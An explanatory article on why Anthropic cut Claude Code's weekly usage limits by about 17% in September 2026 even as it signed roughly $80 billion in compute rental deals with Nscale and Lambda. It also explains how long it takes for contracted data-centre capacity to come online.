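# Why Anthropic limited Claude Code use while signing $80 billion in computing deals

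## What did Anthropic cut in September 2026, and by how much?

Claude Code is a programming tool from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and Anthropic limits how much each of them may use. On 14 September 2026, it lowered the weekly limit by about 17% from the level of the previous four months. Press reports in late August had said that Anthropic had agreed to rent about $80 billion of computing capacity from two cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

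The 17% figure is correct, but it is calculated from a limit that was temporarily raised for a promotion. The new limit is 25% higher than the one in force before May 2026.

### Tokens, inference and the subscription plans

A language model reads requests and writes answers in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, and every token it reads or writes takes some work on a chip. The industry calls these chips, along with the power and buildings they need, compute. Some compute goes to training, which produces a model, and most of the rest goes to inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Anthropic runs inference whenever a subscriber uses Claude Code, so limits on the tool are limits on inference.

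Claude Code is a coding agent. Given an instruction such as "find out why this test fails", it reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and carries on without waiting for a prompt at each step, whereas a chatbot stops after each answer until somebody types again. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) says that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, but automated work has no such natural limit. A flat fee is much harder to offer when customers can leave the tool running overnight than when their own attention limits how much they use it.

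Individuals can subscribe to Pro for $20 a month or to Max for $100 or $200. The two Max tiers are labelled 5x and 20x, which a lawsuit disputes. Organisations buy Team or Enterprise plans. Each member of a Team plan has a separate allowance. According to *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026), a Standard seat gets 1.25 times the Pro allowance per session and a Premium seat gets 6.25 times. Enterprise customers pay either by the seat, with limits like those of the other plans, or for what they use. Developers and businesses can also use Claude without a subscription through its API, which connects it to other software, and pay per token.

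### How the two limits work together

A subscription has two usage limits. The five-hour limit applies to a session that starts with the subscriber's first message and resets five hours later. The weekly limit applies to seven days of use and resets at a fixed time. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, explains that the five-hour limit catches intense bursts and the weekly limit catches sustained heavy use. The same work counts toward both, and the session stops when the subscriber reaches either one. The subscriber can then wait for the reset or buy extra usage at API rates.

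A company with a five-hour limit would also want a weekly limit to restrain subscribers who keep the agent busy day and night. The 168 hours in a week are enough for 33 full five-hour windows, while a developer who works eight hours a day, five days a week, opens about ten. Without a weekly limit, a subscriber who used every window fully could use more than three times as much as that developer on the same plan without ever exceeding the five-hour limit.

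Anthropic faced this situation in the summer of 2025. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* reports that developers on the $200 plan had been blocked after only a few requests, with no explanation from the company. On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Pro and Max, to begin on 28 August. In wording recorded that day by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said that some subscribers were running Claude Code continuously in the background, and that one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Even $10,000, the bottom of that range, is fifty times the monthly fee. Anthropic did not specify whether it measured usage at API prices or at its own cost, and the two could differ a good deal.

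In its email to subscribers, preserved in a discussion thread called *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic also complained that some customers were sharing accounts or reselling access, against its rules. It wrote that this behaviour and the round-the-clock use were "impacting system capacity for all", and it presented the weekly limits as a way to make the service more equitable. It estimated that they would apply to fewer than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic also acknowledged that the service was having reliability problems at the time, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits devs call foul*. Strained capacity was therefore part of the official reasoning for weekly limits from the start, a year before the dispute over the 17%.

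In 2025 the company did attach rough quantities to the limits. It stated them as hours of use per week with two models, Sonnet and the larger, more expensive Opus. Vonk reproduces the ranges:

| Plan (monthly price) | Sonnet, hours per week | Opus, hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Pro ($20) | 40 to 80 | not included |
| Max ($100) | 140 to 280 | 15 to 35 |
| Max ($200) | 240 to 480 | 24 to 40 |

The ranges are wide because an hour of light editing and an hour of work across a large codebase use very different numbers of tokens. Several of the Sonnet figures exceed the 168 hours in a week, so users could reach them only by running more than one session at a time. The Opus cap was far tighter. Even the most expensive plan covered at most 40 hours a week, too few to run Opus continuously. The $200 plan cost twice as much as the $100 plan but allowed only about 1.7 times the Sonnet hours.

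### The promotion of May to September 2026

On 13 May 2026 Anthropic raised the weekly Claude Code limit by 50% for a limited time. A week earlier it had doubled the five-hour limit with no end date, and it announced that change in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Much of the later confusion came from mixing up the two increases.

The weekly increase applied to Pro, Max and Team plans and to Enterprise customers on older seat-based contracts. It excluded free accounts and Enterprise seats billed by usage. It covered all use of Claude Code, whether in the terminal, an editor extension, the desktop app or on the web. Limits on the Claude chat apps and Claude Cowork did not change. Eligible subscribers received the increase automatically.

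Anthropic kept moving the end date, and published accounts disagree about how often. Vonk, writing on 23 August, called the latest extension the fourth but listed only four end dates, which implies three extensions. The software blogger paddo (2026) also listed four end dates in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, but not the same four. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* counted four extensions without dating them.

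Anthropic extended the promotion four times. It was originally due to end on 13 July, a date that both Vonk and paddo give. Anthropic's help page, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), gives the end date as 19 July and notes that this was already an extension. By 18 July the company had renamed the page, and *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave a new end date of 19 August, which is missing from paddo's list. Anthropic later changed the date to 31 August under the same title. On 29 August it announced that the increase would stay in place until the new limits began on 14 September. Notebookcheck's count is right if it includes this last extension, and Vonk's was one too high on the day he wrote.

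The extensions added six days, a month, twelve days and thirteen days, which doubled the length of the promotion from 62 days to 124. They also came late. The version of the help page that gives the 19 August deadline is dated 18 July, one day before the previous deadline. The extension to 31 August came on 18 August, also one day before the deadline. For much of the summer, subscribers could not have known what their limit would be two weeks later.

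Every version of the page also stated that weekly limits would afterward "return to their standard levels", with no change to plan or billing. Under those terms, subscribers would lose the whole increase.

The post of 18 August gave the first sign of another outcome. According to Vonk's paraphrase, Anthropic hoped to make the higher limit permanent but warned that strong demand might make capacity tight over the coming weeks. Vonk describes the hope as new. *Claude Code's September Rate Limit Change Is a Cut*, from MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, says Anthropic expressed it with every extension. Vonk's account is better supported, because MindStudio quotes none of the earlier posts and the July versions of the help page don't mention this hope.

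Vonk also suggests why Anthropic might have preferred a series of short extensions to a decision. The company has to honor a permanent limit even on its busiest day, with its most demanding customers using its most expensive model, but it has to honor a promotion only until an end date it chooses. Anthropic did not give this reason, but Vonk's inference fits the pattern of dates and a message that combined hope of permanence with a warning about capacity.

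### The announcement of 29 August

Eleven days later, Anthropic's account for developers wrote on X that from 14 September it was "permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%", and that the 50% increase would stay until then. According to a copy of the post by the developer Manton Reece, it went on to say that, compared with that day's level, "this works out to a 17% reduction in weekly limits on Claude Code". Reece called it the most convoluted way possible to announce a change in limits, and needed several readings to conclude that it was bad news.

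If the standard limit in force before 13 May is taken as 100, the promotion raised it to 150, and the new permanent limit is 125, which keeps half of the temporary increase. The new limit is 25% higher than the standard limit. It is also 25 points lower than the promotional limit of 150, a cut of 16.7%, which Anthropic rounded to 17%. If the promotion had lapsed, as the help page had said it would, the limit would have fallen from 150 to 100, a drop of 33.3%.

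For a subscriber who works at a steady pace and had been using exactly the full promotional allowance, the new limit runs out after five days and twenty hours instead of seven days. Anyone who had been using less than five sixths of that allowance could carry on as before. The cut affected subscribers nearer their limit, especially teams that had planned their work around the summer level. Le Monde Informatique's *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %*, published two days after the change took effect, lists three options for such a team if its workload stays constant: use the tool less, accept more interruptions, or buy more capacity.

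The change covered the plans that had received the promotion: Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise. The five-hour limit stayed at twice its pre-May level, while the weekly limit is now 1.25 times its pre-May level. Subscribers can therefore do more in each five-hour window and more over the week than they could before May, but the weekly limit covers only about 63% as many full five-hour windows.

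Saini reports that Anthropic set the new level after evaluating how much Claude Code capacity it could sustainably provide. The company also promised "changes that will make it feel like you're getting more from Claude" and more visibility and control over usage, but gave no details. Days earlier, OpenAI had also tightened its terms by bringing back a five-hour limit on Codex, its competing coding tool, according to Notebookcheck.

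The order in which Anthropic presented the two percentages caused most of the anger. The post with the 25% drew 5.4 million views by early September, according to paddo, and X users attached a Community Note, a correction that appears beneath a post, to point out the reduction. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, called the announcement "doublespeak" and "a straightforward lie". Paddo argues that it wasn't a lie because neither statement was false. Anthropic led with the flattering baseline and gave the unflattering one straight afterwards. That seems right, though a reader who saw only the first post would have misunderstood what was about to happen to their account.

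A more serious complaint is that Anthropic first announced the raise alone, then deleted the post and published a corrected one after users objected. MindStudio describes the announcement as "posted, pulled, and reposted in clarified form". *Anthropic's "increase" feels like a downgrade with better PR*, a short commentary by claudenews (2026), also mentions a deleted thread, citing an article on the news site BleepingComputer. But paddo checked the posts and found the original still online with the Community Note attached, and the 17% sentence in the thread's second post, published in the same minute. Notebookcheck also reports that the figure was in a threaded reply, and Saini's report of 29 August already includes it.

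The check by paddo is good evidence about the surviving thread but weaker evidence that no earlier one existed, because a corrected repost would also show both figures together, minutes or seconds apart. Neither MindStudio nor claudenews reproduces any text from a deleted post, and MindStudio dates the announcement to 30 August, a day late, so it may not have followed the events closely. The deletion is best treated as unproven. Either way, Anthropic itself published the 17% figure on 29 August, sixteen days before the reduction took effect.

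### What the percentages leave out

Nobody outside Anthropic can convert these percentages into an amount of work, because the company published no token figures for the new limits or for the standard limit they are based on. The 2025 hour ranges apply to models it has since replaced, and Vonk advises treating them as order-of-magnitude estimates. Subscribers can type `/usage` to see how much of their own allowance they have used, but not how large that allowance is compared with last month's or anyone else's.

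Outsiders also can't confirm that the standard limit stayed the same between August 2025 and May 2026. In its 2025 email, Anthropic reserved the right to adjust limits as it learned how developers used the tool. If the standard limit changed during that period, "25% above standard" would still be accurate but would refer to a different amount of usage.

How much work fits inside a limit also depends on what Anthropic counts toward it. According to Saini, the factors that affect consumption include the choice of model and the length and complexity of the conversation. For Pro and Max subscribers, ordinary Claude chats draw on the same allowance as Claude Code, and Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page how an increase for Claude Code alone works inside that shared allowance. The counting rules also changed over the summer. In mid-August, Claude Code began starting new sessions on Pro,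 Max and Team plans in "auto mode", in which a background check approves or blocks each of the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. MindStudio reports that these checks no longer count against the limits. That would give heavy users of auto mode back part of the lost sixth, but no published figure shows how much.

The number of people affected is just as uncertain. The estimate of fewer than 5% of subscribers dates from July 2025, and Anthropic has not updated it. Since then, use of the tool has spread, the models have changed and Anthropic has adjusted the limits at least twice. The significance of a 17% reduction depends on whether it affects one subscriber in fifty or one in three, and the public evidence is not enough to tell.

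"Cut" is a fair word for what happened on 14 September. People who used their full allowance got a sixth less than the week before, and Anthropic itself called this a reduction. But the word is misleading if it suggests that the company broke a promise, since the promotion's terms had announced a larger drop. According to paddo, such terms stop mattering after sixteen weeks, because users base their expectations on what the product does and feel the end of such a long increase as a loss. Vonk's experience partly supports this. He knew the terms, kept his essential weekly jobs within the standard limit, and used the extra room only for experiments and other work he could postpone. Yet he admits that his week had settled around the higher limit.

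Anthropic is rationing Claude Code only at the subscription price. Each subscriber gets a fixed quota, and one who uses it up can keep working immediately by paying API rates, which paddo puts far above what a heavy user effectively pays per token under a flat fee. The word "rationed" also implies a shortage, and the company's own statements give that some support. On 18 August it warned of tight capacity, and on 29 August it cited what it could sustainably provide. It did not say how much capacity it lacked, or for how long.

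## What did the $80 billion buy, and when will it run?

The $80 billion is the sum of two rental agreements, $45 billion with Nscale and $35 billion with Lambda, that became public within a week of each other. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* gave this total when news of the second deal broke. Both suppliers run clouds built around Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most widely used for AI. Anthropic will pay to use data centres for several years but won't own the chips or the buildings. The data centres were still unfinished when it signed. Nscale plans to switch on the first of its capacity in late 2027, about fifteen months after Anthropic lowered the Claude Code limits.

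### Nscale in West Virginia

Nscale is a London company that began in 2024 as a spin-off from an Australian bitcoin miner. ITPro's *Reports* describes a six-year agreement for about 460 megawatts (MW) at the Monarch Compute Campus in Mason County, West Virginia, citing what sources told CNBC in late August. The industry measures data centres in megawatts, a unit of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* repeats Bloomberg's estimate that 460 MW is roughly what 345,000 American homes draw at any one time. The campus will generate its own electricity from natural gas, without relying on the public grid.

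Anthropic is to take the first of three buildings, which Nscale will fill with Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation. In March 2026 Nscale had signed a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) and about 430,000 of the same chips, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*. Microsoft withdrew over the summer, which freed the space for Anthropic.

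The late 2027 start date was set before Anthropic's deal. In a March press release carried by the newswire AAP, Nscale promised to deliver the Microsoft capacity "across multiple tranches beginning in late 2027". Verdict, citing Bloomberg's sources, gives late 2027 for Anthropic as well. Since the date stayed the same when the tenant changed, it probably reflects how fast Nscale thinks it can build, not when Anthropic wanted the capacity. If Anthropic's share also arrives in tranches, the full 460 MW will come after late 2027.

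In August, all of this came from anonymous sources. Anthropic had not answered ITPro's questions, and an Nscale spokesperson could not confirm the details. Nscale confirmed the deal on 18 September, four days after the new limits took effect, when it filed to sell shares in New York. To do this, a company must submit a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, and it is legally liable for false statements in the form. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing lists a series of agreements with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the same sum and the same 460 MW. The press had rounded the sum to $45 billion, and it is the maximum the agreements could be worth.

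Nscale also disclosed that nobody had yet committed to finance the Anthropic build. It had deployed 25,000 GPUs across all its sites and had taken in $140.6 million of revenue in the first half of the year. At the ratio of chips to power in the Microsoft plan, 460 MW would hold about 147,000 GPUs, nearly six times Nscale's deployed total. Nscale had not built at this scale before and still had to raise the money, so late 2027 is only a target. Anthropic still wanted more capacity from Nscale, and by October the two companies were negotiating a second agreement of the same size and price at Monarch, according to Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026).

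### Lambda in Texas

Less is certain about the other $35 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and one anonymous source confirmed it to Reuters. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) dates that confirmation to 31 August, two days after Anthropic announced the lower limits. The money buys about 350 MW at a site in Nueces County, Texas, according to Outlook Business's summary of the Reuters report. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, also cites an unnamed source for the six-year term.

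The arrangement has an unusual number of layers. Hut 8, a company that moved from cryptocurrency mining into AI data centres, is developing the site. Nvidia holds the lease, Lambda will run the data centre with Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic will rent the computing capacity from Lambda. Nvidia has also invested in both Lambda and Anthropic. In July Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease worth $19.6 billion with an "investment-grade customer", meaning one that lenders consider very likely to pay. The *Financial Times* later identified Nvidia as the tenant of Hut 8's 1 GW campus, Beacon Point. Nvidia's role as tenant probably helps with the financing, because a developer can borrow much more easily against rent promised by Nvidia than against rent promised by a start-up.

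Published accounts disagree about the capacity of the Lambda deal. *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean report that also draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, gives 700 MW, twice the Reuters figure. The price suggests that 350 MW is more likely to be Anthropic's share, though this is only indirect evidence. At 350 MW, Lambda's price per megawatt would be close to Nscale's, while at 700 MW it would be about half Nscale's for the same kind of service.

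Outlook Business, Tom's Guide and 정 all describe a site still in development, and none of them says when it will open. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic generally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Counted from the end of August 2026, that lead time would mean a start between late August 2027 and the end of February 2028. This range is an inference from Anthropic's usual practice, not a date from Lambda or Hut 8. A site under development on 31 August is very unlikely to be serving Claude users on 14 September.

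Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) names Nscale and Lambda among the suppliers but gives no separate sum for either. Both deals are therefore confirmed. Nscale's own filing gives the price and size of its deal.

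Kahn's figures offer a rough check on the reported $35 billion price of the Lambda deal. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That leaves about $85 billion for other suppliers. The reported prices of the Nscale and Lambda deals total $79.6 billion, which fits within that amount. This supports the $35 billion price but doesn't prove it, because part of the $85 billion could be going to other companies.

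### The price of a megawatt-year

Dividing a contract's total price by its megawatts and its length in years gives the cost of one megawatt of working AI capacity for one year. This makes contracts of different sizes and lengths comparable.

Nscale's $45 billion for 460 MW over six years works out to about $16.3 million per megawatt-year, or $16.2 million using the exact ceiling of $44.6 billion. Lambda's $35 billion for 350 MW over six years works out to about $16.7 million. The Lambda figure would fall to $8.3 million if the site supplies 700 MW. It also assumes a six-year term, so a longer term would lower it proportionally and a shorter one would raise it.

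If Nscale fits about 147,000 GPUs into Anthropic's building, Anthropic will pay about $51,000 a year per GPU, or a little under $6 an hour, whether or not the GPU is in use.

Most of this pays for hardware. TNW reports, from planning documents, that the full Monarch campus and its power plant will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Anthropic's share, in proportion to its 460 MW, would be about $24 billion. Its rent of $7.5 billion a year would cover that in a little over three years, before fuel, staff and interest. Renting a site without chips is far cheaper. In July 2026 Anthropic leased one in Hawesville, Kentucky, from TeraWulf, another data-centre developer, for $19 billion over 20 years. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) gives the site's capacity as up to 401 MW, with a first phase in the second half of 2027.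 At 401 MW, the rent is about $2.4 million per megawatt-year, a seventh of the Nscale rate.

### Everything else Anthropic had signed

The two August deals joined a long list of computing agreements. Most of the firm figures come from Anthropic's prospectus and its November amendments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and the period each contract covers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covers the agreements with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company.

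Figures for power capacity are harder to find and come mostly from earlier announcements. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives about 3.5 GW for Google, arriving from 2027 to 2031, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 GW. Both give up to 5 GW for Amazon. Google develops its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon makes its own, called Trainium.

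| Supplier | Size | Cost | Start | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | 3.5 to 5 GW of new TPUs | At least $121.3bn to July 2033, plus an estimated $125bn to $150bn for 2028–2031 | April 2026 for the cloud contract, 2027 for the new TPUs | Sean; InterCapital; Futurum Group |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | At least $110.0bn to April 2036 | May 2026 | Sean; InterCapital |
| SpaceX | About 300 MW in the first deal | Up to $120.5bn through 2029, over several deals | May 2026 | Forlini; ITPro |
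| Microsoft | Not given | At least $44.9bn to June 2033 | November 2026 | Sean |
| Fluidstack | Not given | $50bn | Not given | Tom's Guide |
| AMD | Not given | $5bn | Not given | ITPro |
| Nscale | About 460 MW | Up to $44.6bn over six years | Late 2027 | Deutscher; ITPro |
| Lambda | About 350 MW | $35bn over six years | Not given | Outlook Business; Kitson |

The rows cover different kinds of contract. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services, in which they own and run everything. Fluidstack develops and operates data centres for Anthropic's exclusive use, an approach Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. The first such facility opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, which does not name the builder. The list omits TeraWulf, as well as agreements ITPro mentions with Oracle and with Akamai, the latter worth $11.6 billion and meant for work on ordinary processors.

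A contract's start date is the earliest day the supplier may begin delivering, and most of the capacity usually comes later. Amazon, for example, did not deliver its 5 GW in May 2026. Even Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud companies, signed in November 2025 for a contract period that began a year later, in November 2026.

SpaceX is the exception in the table because it already had running clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, to rent out, so a deal announced in May could raise Claude's limits that month. The original contract cost $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. By October, Anthropic had signed further deals with SpaceX that raised the maximum total from $45 billion to $120.5 billion.

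### Why the published totals differ

Press reports put Anthropic's total commitments at anywhere from $475 billion to more than $900 billion, though nearly all of them draw on the same prospectus. The totals differ because reporters counted different things and Anthropic kept signing deals.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475bn | Kahn | Cloud purchases |
| $542bn to $567bn | Forlini | $417bn of signed deals, plus the estimate for Google's TPUs in 2028–2031 |
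| Up to $750bn | Kahn | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| $895.4bn | Sean | Compute and infrastructure commitments in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9bn | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November |

The last figure, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), is the most complete, but it excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on TPUs from 2028, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. Adding that estimate would bring the total to just over $1 trillion. The two August deals make up about 9% of the $900.9 billion.

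Chip leases explain much of the gap between the low and high totals. In a chip lease, Anthropic rents the hardware itself, often from a special-purpose company that exists only to own it. For TPUs, the news outlet Forkast reports that investors lend to such a company, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' value to protect the lenders. Forlini reports that Anthropic owes $125.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, over five-year leases of this kind. That sum and the upper TPU estimate of $150 billion add up to about $275 billion, which matches the gap between Kahn's two totals. If Kahn reached $750 billion by adding those two figures, part of that total is an estimate and not a signed obligation.

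Forlini says Anthropic signed $417 billion of deals on 31 December 2025, but that date must be wrong. Global Data Center Hub found in the prospectus that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025, along with $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun. By 30 June 2026 the purchase commitments had reached $265.6 billion and the unstarted leases $321.4 billion, and Anthropic later added about $245 billion of obligations. These categories overlap, so adding them up would count some commitments twice. The figures still show that Anthropic signed most of its commitments in 2026, some of them only weeks before it cut the limits. The title of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* also supports this timing.

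By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. This is the clearest official measure of the capacity it had contracted for but could not yet use. The leases begin at various dates between 2026 and 2028.

### What Anthropic owes before the capacity arrives

Much of this money is due whether or not Anthropic needs the capacity. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Google and Amazon enforce this through what Sean calls a true-up, a final payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of services from Amazon by the end of its contract, it would still owe the remaining $10 billion. Some power and data-centre agreements include take-or-pay payments, run for 20 years and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, according to Global Data Center Hub.

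The obligation depends on delivery, however. Sean stresses that the three big clouds are paid only as each block of capacity comes into service. The Microsoft contract explicitly lets Anthropic cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic can't easily back out of its other minimums. For example, it can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

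Neither Nscale nor Lambda has published its payment schedule, and a young supplier may well ask for a deposit. If their contracts follow the same pattern, Anthropic will pay most of the $80 billion between late 2027 and the end of 2033. Its $900.9 billion in total commitments also falls due mostly in later years, with $70.7 billion (about 8%) due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

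The August deals therefore didn't divert money from Claude Code. According to Sean, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could have paid for more compute that month if any supplier had had it ready.

### How much was running in September 2026

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Sean reports, which is $39.4 billion at a yearly rate. If Anthropic paid about as much per megawatt as it will pay Nscale, that money would have rented an average of 2.4 GW of running capacity from July to September.

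The figure for mid-September was probably higher, because spending was growing fast from $5.6 billion in the second quarter. If spending rose steadily between the two quarters, it had reached an annual rate of about $45 billion by mid-September, enough for 2.8 GW.

The weak point of this estimate is the price. Nscale's rate applies to the newest Nvidia chips, and Anthropic does much of its work on older chips or on Google's and Amazon's, which may well cost less for the same power. At $10 million per megawatt-year, the mid-September spending would have rented 4.5 GW. But the price could also be higher than Nscale's rate, because part of the bill covers storage, networks and ordinary processors, and capacity available at short notice may carry a premium. At $20 million per megawatt-year in all, the quarter's average would fall to about 2 GW. Both prices are assumptions chosen to bracket Nscale's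 rate. A reasonable range for September is 2 to 4.5 GW, with a best guess a little under 3.

Converting between dollars and megawatts can give misleading results, as the SpaceX contract shows. Its original price was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. For the roughly 300 MW given in early reports, that is $50 million per megawatt-year, three times what Nscale charges. The payment probably also covers capacity in Colossus II that the 300 MW figure leaves out. At Nscale's rate, $15 billion a year would rent about 900 MW.

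Even the top of the range is well below the capacity Anthropic had signed for. The Amazon and Google agreements alone would provide between 8.5 and 10 GW at full size, although Amazon's 5 GW is a maximum and the new TPUs will not start arriving until 2027.

None of the computing capacity Anthropic had running in September came from the $80 billion in deals. Nscale's building was more than a year from opening, and Lambda's was still under development. Together they should eventually provide about 810 MW. Had that been available in September, it would have added nearly 30% to the best estimate of Anthropic's total capacity, or between 18% and 40% across the range of estimates. These figures don't show how much Claude Code would have gained, because the total includes compute for training and for all of Anthropic's other customers.

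Of the contract periods for suppliers in the table, only Google's, Amazon's and SpaceX's were known to be under way when the limits fell. Microsoft's was the next to begin, about seven weeks later.

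## Why does signed capacity take so long to start running?

A data centre cannot run until it has permits, electricity, cooling, chips and a network, so whichever arrives last sets the opening date. Getting from buying the land to delivering the data centre can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction sites through satellite images and local filings. Tenants such as Anthropic usually sign when part of this work is done, so Anthropic typically waits only 12 to 18 months.

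The wait also grows with the size of the order. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that renting less than $30 million worth of GPUs takes almost no time, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant, costing $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three. Anthropic's share of the Monarch campus, at roughly $24 billion, falls in the slowest group.

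### From an empty site to a working model

The developer starts with land and permits. The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that permits take anything from months to years, and an environmental impact statement more than two years. Construction Dive reports that even a good site can stall if the local utility won't commit to a date for supplying power.

Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the wait for a grid connection has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Many developers therefore burn natural gas on site. Monarch will do so without using the public grid, while OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will start on its own gas plant and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Both arrangements need transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which controls the current and cuts it off in a fault.

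Construction takes one to two years, and the walls and roof often go up faster than the rest. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans can't remove that much heat, so builders have to pipe liquid coolant to metal plates on the chips and install chillers outdoors.

Chips arrive about half a year after the order, so a buyer can order them while the building is going up. Technicians then mount and connect the racks. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for the interior work, racks and network. It allows longer if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

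Testing then usually takes some weeks. Engineers run the cooling and the chips at full load and replace whatever fails, because thousands of chips may share one job and a single bad cable can hold up all of them. They also have to adapt the model's software to the type of chip. Code tuned for Nvidia's GPUs will not run efficiently on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and moving to an unfamiliar type can take months. Anthropic already uses all three, so a new building with familiar chips needs much less work. Even for a new generation of chips, engineers can start adapting the software on a few early units long before the building opens.

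Much of this work can happen at the same time. A developer can order transformers before it has a permit, put up the building while the transformers are being made, and have a team elsewhere handle the software. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell Microsoft their electricity. A company with plenty of money can shorten some stages, but builders still can't start without permits, racks can't be installed until the room is finished, and nobody can test a cluster without power and cooling.

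### What was scarce in 2026

Electricity was the main shortage. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* quotes the head of a cloud company, who told the *Wall Street Journal* in April that "the power that's available through 2026 is already all spoken for". Proposed US data centres needing about 600 GW were still looking for power, while projects totalling 183 GW had signed construction or supply agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*.

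These queues are larger than real demand. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record consumption. Knuhtsen and colleagues count 311 GW of that as phantom demand. A developer can file a request with little money and no customer, and may file several for the same project. Even so, a serious project has to wait while the utility reviews the rest.

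Generating power on site with gas turbines also involves a long wait. GE Vernova, one of the three big turbine makers, had orders for 116 GW at the end of June, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had orders for another 69 GW and Mitsubishi for 35 GW (Jaffe, 2026). Many of these orders come from power companies around the world.

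GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the quarter and signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations. At that shipping rate, it would need almost ten years to clear its backlog, so a 2031 delivery date depends on its factories speeding up considerably.

Transformers were nearly as hard to get. In the second quarter of 2025, average waits were 128 weeks for large power transformers, 143 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect a power plant to the lines, and 44 weeks for switchgear, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year, Power Magazine reported. By 2026 the average wait for step-up transformers had passed three years, Business Report found. Sometimes one small part causes the delay. Manufacturers were quoting three to five years for a type of bushing, an insulated fitting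 that large transformers need.

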